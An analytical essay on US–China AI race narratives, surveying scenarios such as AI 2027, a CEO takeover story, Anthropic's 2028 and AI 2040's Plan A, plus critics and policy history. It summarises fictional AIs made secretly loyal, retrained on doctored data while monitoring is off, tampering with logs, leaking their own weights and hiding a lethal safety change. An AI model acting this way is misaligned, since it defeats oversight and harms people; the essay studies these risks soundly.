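At that meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the US opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on basic safeguards,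 but a minor financial site is weak evidence for such a major claim. An analyst quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

The positions resemble those in *AI 2027*, where the country that is behind asks for restraint and the leader declines. But Xi asked only for coordination on safety, whereas the fictional General Secretary offers a pause, and Xi gave up nothing to get it. Because the trailing side has an interest in requesting restraint anyway, his words are weak evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of AI. In one survey of students at elite Chinese universities, which Klaassen and McDonald cite, misaligned AI ranked last among threats to human survival, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

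The agreed wording covers an exchange of views and a way to report incidents, but doesn't require either country to limit its AI or let the other inspect anything. A working hotline might have saved the two countries that a malfunction destroys in Critch's "Flash War". It would help OpenBrain's committee much less, because its members already know about the danger and need to know whether DeepCent would stop if OpenBrain did.

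## Scenarios that rewrite the rivalry, October 2025 to July 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee carries on because nobody can promise that DeepCent would stop if OpenBrain did. Between October 2025 and July 2026, several writers changed that part of the plot. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published two stories in which the main rivals are American. Anthropic kept China as the rival and treated a Chinese victory as the catastrophe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues then described a deal under which both countries could slow down.

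### A chief executive with secretly loyal AIs

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written by Alex Kastner for the AI Futures Project in October 2025, uses the dates and technology of *AI 2027* but assumes that alignment works. The AIs end up with the goals their developers intend, so the outcome depends on who chooses those goals. Kastner also assumes that nobody can reliably check what an AI's goals are, that one company and one country are far ahead, and that the head of that company wants power.

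In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to push him aside once it understands what he is building. He has a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations, and together they work out how to make all of OpenBrain's AIs secretly loyal to him. A month later he talks a few submissive employees into giving him the access he lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's models on doctored data while part of the monitoring is off. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow OpenBrain's official rules but secretly serves him. The President then sets up a committee to oversee Agent-4, and the chief executive is one of its members.

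Nobody stops the chief executive because nobody knows what he is doing, much as in Gwern's story. China serves mostly as an excuse. He cites the race to put off official oversight, and he claims to need extra access for an investigation prompted by Chinese spies. In 2028 OpenBrain asks the government to merge all American AGI projects, supposedly to stay ahead of China, and this removes the rival AIs that might have exposed him. The heads of the other companies suspect a hidden loyalty, but they find nothing when they test for it. With China so close, officials consider it unthinkable not to use the best AI.

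Kastner had assumed one country has a commanding lead, so the race can't be as tight as the officials believe. By the end, China has a weaker superintelligence, and its diplomats agree with the chief executive on how to divide Earth and space before they meet the President for a ceremony. Fear of China matters much more to this plot than anything China does. Some human characters in *AI 2027* also use the race to justify what they already wanted, but here one man's whole plan relies on that justification.

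Kastner admits that two of his assumptions are in tension. If nobody can inspect an AI's goals, the chief executive can't tell whether Agent-4 is loyal to him or only pretending until it no longer needs him. Kastner hopes this doubt might deter anyone tempted to seize power. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. That range is so wide that it is little more than a sign that they take the possibility seriously.

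Kastner suggests remedies that would not require Beijing's cooperation. The government would require early openness from the companies and monitoring of every employee, including the chief executive. The AIs that companies use internally would have to follow the same rules as the ones they sell. He thinks all this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

The fear is also older than the race narrative. Kastner quotes an early email from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, saying that the company's purpose included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever mentioned Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as the possible dictator, not a foreign government.

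### Three American companies a month apart

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, replaces the single leader of *AI 2027* with three closely matched American companies. At the start of 2027, OpenBrain is only a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals Agent-2, as it does in *AI 2027*.

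Market pressure has largely replaced fear of China as the reason to rush. Each company believes it will lose to the other two if it slows down, and each needs customers and investors to pay for more compute, so they sell powerful agents early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses drugs, and the AI removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four patients in intensive care die. The AI's records show that it knew about the danger of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers.

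NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises safety's share of its compute from 4 to 9 percent. The retrained model seems better, though the company can't rule out that it has only become better at hiding its faults. NeuroMorph puts it to work anyway, because OpenBrain, which devotes 3 percent of its compute to safety, is pulling ahead.

Competition also does some good in Veld's story. Early sales show the public what the models can do, and the hospital deaths lead Congress to demand access to the companies' model weights for security testing. Three companies also try separately to align their models. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that are faster than words but unreadable to people. Elaris waits to use neuralese until it can train such a model without the bad behaviour it saw in its first experiments, and its Elara-3 is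 mostly aligned. Veld thinks that having more developers makes both an aligned and a misaligned AI more likely, and he doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

In October, someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and a shutdown might let China win the race. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. The committee in *AI 2027* split 6–4 over a similar choice. One likely reason for the difference is that this President has a second strong American model, so he can stop the suspect AI without stopping the country's research. He can also give orders to all three companies, which no American president could do with China's DeepCent.

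In this scenario, the misaligned AI escapes to China. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it first lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent it allies with the Chinese model, and by November the US has fallen behind China for the first time. Agent-4 then posts its weights online. It tells dozens of governments that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it.

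In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The AIs then make a deal among themselves. Elara-3 gets a quarter of the universe on behalf of the US and its allies, and the two misaligned AIs get the rest. The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty that shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute for the first few months. Data centres then come back online gradually as better monitoring equipment and treaty-compliant chips become available. Inspectors have to hope that less than 5 percent of compute is hidden.

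Veld had tried other endings and was surprised to come back to something so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He wasn't sure whether this reflected the world or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

One reader thought people would forget four hospital deaths after a day's news, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths for them to remember longer. The objection is serious because Veld relies on the four deaths to make the country react strongly when the memo leaks.

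### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026. Its two scenarios describe the same year and include little about the events that lead up to it. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in the first scenario and only a few months ahead in the second.

Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that better models then help to build their successors, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in algorithms and models too. It grants that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but thinks they keep up only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the US cut off both the chips and the distillation, Anthropic thinks the country might lock in the longer lead by 2028, when the company expects AI to amount to a "country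 of geniuses in a data center".

It therefore proposes that the US close the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, punish distillation and help companies detect it, and promote American AI abroad so that Chinese suppliers can't get established. The rule on overseas computing that took effect in November 2026 closed some of the gaps in the controls. Promoting American AI abroad would also give Anthropic more customers.

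In the good version of 2028, American models have abilities that China won't get until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to write the rules for AI. In the bad version, China's models are slightly weaker than American ones, but its government puts them to use faster. Chinese army hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap AI across the poorer parts of the world.

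The bad scenario is close to present conditions. The largest US–China gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, and most of the range Anthropic hopes for would exceed it.

In both versions, the catastrophe is not a misaligned AI but an authoritarian government that sets the terms for everyone and uses AI for the surveillance and repression that used to need human enforcers. Aschenbrenner feared much the same thing in 2024. Safety is another reason to want a lead, because Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies release models too early and governments reluctant to regulate them. It points out that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety tests as of 2025. When tested with a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

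Those figures are good evidence that the Chinese laboratories took less care, but they don't show that a close race would make American companies careless or that a long lead would make them careful. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of a lead for alignment work. In Anthropic's good scenario the lead is still growing, so nobody seems to have used any of it that way.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

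In ChinAI, Ding compared the paper to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions. The objections that matter most for the scenarios are to the date, the speed at which AI spreads and the choice of only two futures.

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. The company's paper later put it in 2028. Ding, who has worked on AI policy since 2017, says forecasts have put AGI two years away the whole time. The date affects the case for export controls because their drawbacks build up slowly. The controls push China to develop its own advanced chips and rebuild its supply chains so that future controls won't affect them. If AI changes the balance of power only after ten years or more, those drawbacks matter much more and the benefits matter less.

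His joke about the two years seems less apt now that Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. But a country can have such an AI long before it strengthens the country's army or factories, and Ding has the most evidence for this point.

Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, covers more than ten technologies that changed whole economies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, not through striking new weapons.

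He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Klaassen and McDonald, by contrast, think China is ahead in putting AI to use. Robots and ports may differ from office software in this respect.

Ding answers the claim that the world faces either democratic or authoritarian AI by noting that people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and it did not. He thinks people who expect Chinese AI to spread repression are making the same mistake in reverse. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several ways Beijing might handle such a model, including a stricter licensing system that checks hacking ability before release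 and a limited release to selected users, like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos.

A reader who admired Ding's book thought he had not taken seriously the possibility that AI would improve itself very quickly. An AI that did its own research could improve in months, and it might also do much of the work of fitting itself into an organisation. Electricity didn't design better generators or rewire the factories that were slow to adopt it, so Ding's cases would be a poor guide to such an AI.

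Ding had considered this briefly. He cited an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all the code for a product, and who for a while spent every Friday cleaning up the code. He argued that if three people needed that much adjustment, an army will need far more. But that was an early experiment, and AI tools are improving faster than armies are.

Firefox is a better example for Anthropic's argument. With access to Mythos Preview, its developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Software that finds flaws in other software needs no new factories and little retraining, so the old pattern of slow adoption will probably break first in hacking. Drone fleets and supply depots still have to be built and staffed, so Ding's timescale of decades seems more relevant there, though it might shrink to years.

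### A deal with China

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The American government in the story makes good choices by assumption, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The story therefore tests whether a deal could survive a dishonest partner, but not whether an American president would propose one.

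Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the US does | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed | Nothing |
| C | Slows down a little but keeps its lead | Nothing |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even missile strikes | Restraint when attacked |
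| A | Slows down together with China, and each side checks the other | Agreement and inspections |
| S | Shuts down advanced AI development together with China | Agreement and inspections |

Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the American lead was about six months, so Plan C could allow only a few months of caution. He thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and might take more than a decade if only humans did the research.

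Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, explains how the deal would work between governments that don't trust each other. Each would worry that the other was secretly getting new chips. Very few companies design advanced AI chips and very few factories make them, nearly all in the US, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would watch the factories.

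Existing chips are harder to control. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would find 98.5 percent of them this way.

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is being used for, so the chips would move to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Data centres that serve customers would keep their conversations private, but slow connections between chips would make these sites very inefficient for training. Training and research would happen at other sites, which would publish everything they did.

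Publishing the research would also make Kastner's plot much harder, because outsiders could see what data went into each model. Kokotajlo lists secret loyalties among the abuses he wants publication to prevent. Publication would also help companies in other countries catch up, which he considers an advantage because it makes a monopoly less likely.

80,000 Hours' late July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of the monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion. The equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

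The companies would keep training and selling AI under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. In the story, this takes until 2040. Meanwhile the economy nearly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, so the slowdown applies to little besides superintelligence.

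The last part of the deal covers what happens if it breaks down. By then the world would have far more chips than when the deal began, a stock that Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about nine times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal could then take about six weeks.

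The AI Futures Project proposes a deal under which each country could destroy the other's new data centres without killing anyone. China would build some of its new centres in Canada, and the US would build some in Mongolia. Each side might also hold an off switch for the other's machines. If the deal failed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had when it started.

Hendrycks and his colleagues had already proposed deterrence through the threat of sabotage. Under Plan A, the US and China would agree on the targets in advance and place them where an attack is less likely to start a war.

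### The hidden chips and the time limit

Alexander assumes China will cheat as much as it can, hiding 1.5 percent of its chips and using them to train the most dangerous military AI possible. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Under the deal, the two governments therefore have about that long to solve alignment.

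A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In *AI 2027*, China has half as much compute as OpenBrain, so 1.5 percent of China's chips would be a little under 1 percent of OpenBrain's. By Kokotajlo's rule, the hidden project would do research about ten times more slowly, so it would need about ten years to get from automated research to superintelligence if a leading company needed one.

But if the leading company needed only four months, the hidden project would need little more than three years. A deal therefore provides less time if AI can improve itself faster. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties also depended on the speed of the intelligence explosion.

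Publishing all research would also help the cheats, because they could read every new method. To limit this, the plan tries to steer companies towards improving their models with more compute, which a hidden project can't copy.

Alexander adds that a deal that drags on would probably fail for other reasons. The last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a few university computers, and inspectors could not find all of those.

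The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden Chinese project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success in the scenario and so would not be worth starting. A reader of its blog replied that slowing the US down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if the hidden project failed. This seems right but incomplete, because a government that valued the American slowdown would also want the deal to last, and the bigger its secret project, the more likely the Americans would be to find it and walk out. Such a government would probably cheat only a little, which the plan already assumes.

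### Why China would sign and Washington might not

Alexander gives two reasons why China would agree. Its leaders would share American fears that AI was moving too fast and might end in catastrophe. They would also know they were losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks with China on safety go best when the US is far ahead.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that these terms would appeal to Beijing but thinks Washington would refuse them for the same reason. China would get American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the front. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Verifying compliance doesn't help if no division of the gains is acceptable to both countries.

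He also doubts that China would want the deal. The Party might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. He doesn't think any system can work without trust, because each country would have to believe the other's count of its chips and rely on the inspectors not to spy. If data centres are easy to destroy, an enemy might be tempted to strike first during a false alarm.

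According to Friedman, individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Together these figures imply a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance that the two countries adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade.

Friedman's point about the division of gains is probably the best objection to the plan, but how much it matters depends on how dangerous Washington thinks AI is. In the simple two-country game, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the leading country prefers a joint halt once the risk of disaster passes 10 percent. A president who thought the risk was 5 percent would see Plan A as giving away a lead, while one who thought it was 50 percent would be giving up very little. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under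 current conditions, but Trump, who opposes global rules on AI, evidently doesn't.

Kokotajlo, quoted in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), argues that the leader might still hold back. Nuclear arms control shows that the stronger side will sometimes restrain itself, and he thinks the US has better reasons to do so with AI. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, and no president could use them to become a dictator at home. He expects the deal to look less like a treaty than like the alliance against Hitler, in which American and Soviet staff planned together constantly while Soviet spies tried to steal the secrets of the Manhattan Project. But that alliance formed against an enemy that was already invading, and most officials do not yet see misaligned AI as that kind of threat.

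Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and inspections of a few declared civilian sites, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is about all the two governments have achieved so far.

### Regulating at home first

Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo regretted the order of events in his story, in which almost nothing important happens in the US until the deal with China is done. He told Lawfare on 3 August that the US should probably regulate its own companies seriously first and then invite China to match it.

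His reason was political. He argued that Americans want regulation whatever China does, and that Beijing would be more likely to accept rules the US had already adopted, whereas hawks argue that the US can't act at home until it knows China will do the same. He was encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies asking that the government be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. One rule he has in mind would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research.

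In the 80,000 Hours interview he also argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If so, the US would lose much less of its lead by regulating at home than the race narrative implies.

Anthropic uses the same dependence to argue for the opposite policy. If Chinese companies rely on copying American models, the US can pull further ahead by stopping the copying, or it can slow down without much fear that China will overtake it. If Ding is right that nobody has shown how much Chinese companies depend on copying, Anthropic's measures might achieve less than it hopes and Kokotajlo's slowdown might be riskier.

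If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could probably catch up within months by copying. Their speed after that would depend on their own research and chips, and nobody has been able to measure it while they have had American models to learn from.

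## Do race stories feed the race?

Kokotajlo regretted an order of events in *AI 2040* that matched the hawks' case for waiting for China. Other critics make the broader complaint that stories about a race between the two countries help cause one, even when written as warnings.

The complaint that race stories feed the race is older than the scenarios. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh weighed the risks of race talk alongside those of a real race. They were concerned about careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

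Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. Rendall and colleagues quote his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Looser talk of an AI race had other sources. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, quotes Vladimir Putin as saying in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

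### Belief, interest and framing

Critics claim in three different ways that race stories feed the race, and each claim needs different evidence. One is that each country speeds up because it believes stories that the other is racing. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race metaphor may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. One government invests more in AI to be safe, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each new investment looks like proof that the race is real. Rendall and colleagues have this loop in mind when they warn the US against provoking China into a race.

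*Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) gives a precedent for half of this loop. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners thought as they did, so they projected a large Soviet lead in bombers and long-range missiles. Soviet planners, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, had instead put their effort into shorter-range weapons, and the US built quickly to close gaps that didn't exist. The example shows that a false story can speed up the country that believes it, but it doesn't show the Soviet Union speeding up in reply, which the critics' argument also needs.

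A second form of the argument is that companies invoke China to win contracts, investment and looser rules, which works whether or not they believe what they say. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies, "run against each other". Rendall and colleagues compare the tech industry with earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats because they had inside information and a stake in competitive policies.

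The remaining form of the argument is that race stories frame the contest as one a country can only win or lose, so readers overlook its other options. Arbel and Tokson list some of these, including shared safety standards, a slower pace at the frontier and agreements on military AI.

A separate worry is that AI models, which learn from text, might learn to lie and seize control from stories about AIs that do. Gwern's fictional model does roughly this when it recognises itself in the story of Clippy. This risk would depend on how a story portrays AIs, whether or not it includes a rival country. Testing it would require experiments on training, rather than evidence of what governments do about China.

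### What a story would have to change

Nobody reads stories in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, so anything it implies about them is an inference. The obvious place for a story to act is enmity, the number from 0 to 1 for how much a team minds a rival's safe win. With two teams that don't know how capable they are, and a capability ceiling of 1, both take every precaution as long as enmity is 0.5 or less. Above that, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(2e). If a story raised both sides' enmity by 0.1, the effect would depend on where they started:

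| Enmity before the story | Enmity after | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 44% | 50% |

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" describes full enmity almost exactly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials could use the same reasoning to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A committed hawk is already close to full enmity, so another frightening story probably changes his view little. It could have much more effect on someone who wants his own country to win but could live with the other country winning.

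This applies in Beijing too. A Chinese official who found the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* plausible, including its secret treaty and coup, would worry much more about an American victory than one who expected to keep his job afterward.

In this version of the model, the danger vanishes only if each side thinks a safe win by the other would be at least half as good as its own. It might be enough for the loser to be confident of keeping its government and getting a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China both, but only once it could see that it was losing, when most of the racing would be over.

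*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a newer paper from the research group GovAI, models when states will use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. It suggests that hostility matters more in a close race. In the model, if the rivals are very hostile and nearly level, the trailing state cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is far behind, it waits unless it catches up. If that is right, stories that raise hostility would do more harm when China is six months behind than when it is two years behind.

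A story could also change what a government expects its rival to do. In the simple two-country game where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent. A country should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If a story lowered a president's estimate of that likelihood from 60 percent to 30, the sensible choice would change from pausing to racing, even though nothing about the AI or the rival had changed.

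At a 5 percent risk of disaster, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so race stories don't affect the decision. People who think advanced AI is very dangerous therefore have the most reason to worry about self-fulfilling stories, and they also write most of these scenarios.

### Intentions, silence and treaties

In *Se Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong exchange between a critic of the scenario and its defenders, one defender cites a footnote in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors discuss writers who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who want democracies to get to AGI first, but they treat *AI 2027* as predicting a race without endorsing it. The plot supports this reading,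 since nearly everyone dies in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing.

The critic answers that intentions don't determine how people read a text. The critic argues that readers take *AI 2027* as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI, because the arms-race thriller overwhelms the safety argument. The critic also points out that DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings and only an American AI turns out well, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same project.

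That is a fair account of the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it to show "a more hopeful way things could end", so readers looking for advice would naturally turn to it, and they would find a short pause followed by an American victory. The account doesn't fit the race ending, in which OpenBrain's AI is as treacherous as the Chinese one. A defender adds that if American AI companies vanished, DeepCent would probably build the same kind of misaligned system. The critic replies that a story meant to show that the winner doesn't matter shouldn't have made the contest its main plot. But the plot needs the rivalry to explain why frightened people carry on, and that reason is realistic.

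Another reply is that keeping quiet about the rivalry wouldn't end it. A commenter in the same exchange points out that American policymakers had been competing with China for over a decade and that "we must beat China" is their default response to any new technology. This is correct, but it answers only part of the charge. A country can recover from losing a competition over drones or phone networks. Stories about a decisive advantage present the rivalry as one the loser wouldn't survive, which raises enmity in the race model.

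The best reply is probably that a treaty needs real parties, and nobody could negotiate a halt between the invented firms in Critch's Production Web. *AI 2040* can estimate how many chips investigators would miss and where each side's data centres should go because it names two countries and works out what each would want. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans fail once someone games out how they would work, a test he calls "scenario scrutiny". Racing is one of those plans, as *AI 2027* showed for Aschenbrenner's hope of using part of a lead to work on safety.

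### What Washington heard before the scenarios

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That was seven years before *Situational Awareness*. Companies and officials soon began using the fear to justify things they wanted, and each row below gives an example.

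| Year | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars of government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | No strict limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models |
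| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024, the US-China commission called for an American Manhattan Project. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal.

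As head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the President that "America Must Win the AI War". That March he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that an American bid for dominance would invite sabotage. One can want the US to win without wanting a Manhattan Project, but the advertisement didn't make that distinction.

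Officials sometimes justified a decision by citing a Chinese threat that emerged only after they had made it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

People who accept the race narrative also draw opposite conclusions from it. The Biden administration and Anthropic concluded that the US should deny China advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. The Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China with conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government isn't racing consistently. Interests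 seem to explain these positions more than belief in the race does, since people use the same story to justify both selling and withholding chips, and each company's conclusion suits its business.

There is better evidence of sincere belief among Biden's officials. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with them came back to China. The same officials had imposed broad chip export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and 20 months before *Situational Awareness*. Transformer attributes the controls partly to the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It names Jason Matheny among the people who laid the groundwork. He had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that published the 2013 race model. So some of the people who brought the idea of a decisive advantage into government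 came from the same small field as the scenario writers, and did so before the scenarios existed.

There are fewer independent sources here than citations. Transformer's article draws largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his essay. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy. However, most of the argument relies on testimony, advertisements and contracts that are on the public record.

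There is much less evidence that the race narrative has been self-fulfilling in China. China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, so "fiction" is too strong a word for the companies' part in the race. But Zhipu had raised only around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American race talk, which began in 2017, had not produced a Chinese race to AGI by the spring of 2026.

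Race talk may have done less obvious damage by weakening the people on the other side who want to slow down. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark passed on by one witness, but the effect is believable.

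### Congress and the postponed order

In May 2025, five weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Altman testified at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes race language from both parties. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Arbel and Tokson add the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. They also quote lobbyists who wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws and said a patchwork of state laws would slow the US down.

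None of these lines mentions AGI, superintelligence or a scenario. They are about jobs, markets and military strength, and Cruz or Schumer could have said the same about semiconductors. They are good evidence that the race framing is strong in Congress, but they do little to show that the scenarios put it there.

The idea of a race with China can decide policy, or at least provide an excuse for it. On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary process for the government to review the most advanced models before release. The White House called off the ceremony roughly three hours beforehand, with some invited executives already on planes, according to Lawfare. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

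Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all talked to Trump since the previous evening. A source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also attributes the delay to the lobbying.

The China argument was weak here. The review was voluntary, and the leading companies already let the government's testing centre examine their models. Checking a finished model before release also doesn't stop a company from training the next one. The argument didn't prevail for long, because the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days later. The episode is the clearest example of the interest form of the charge, because people who disliked a rule for other reasons had a respectable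 objection ready, and the President used it in public.

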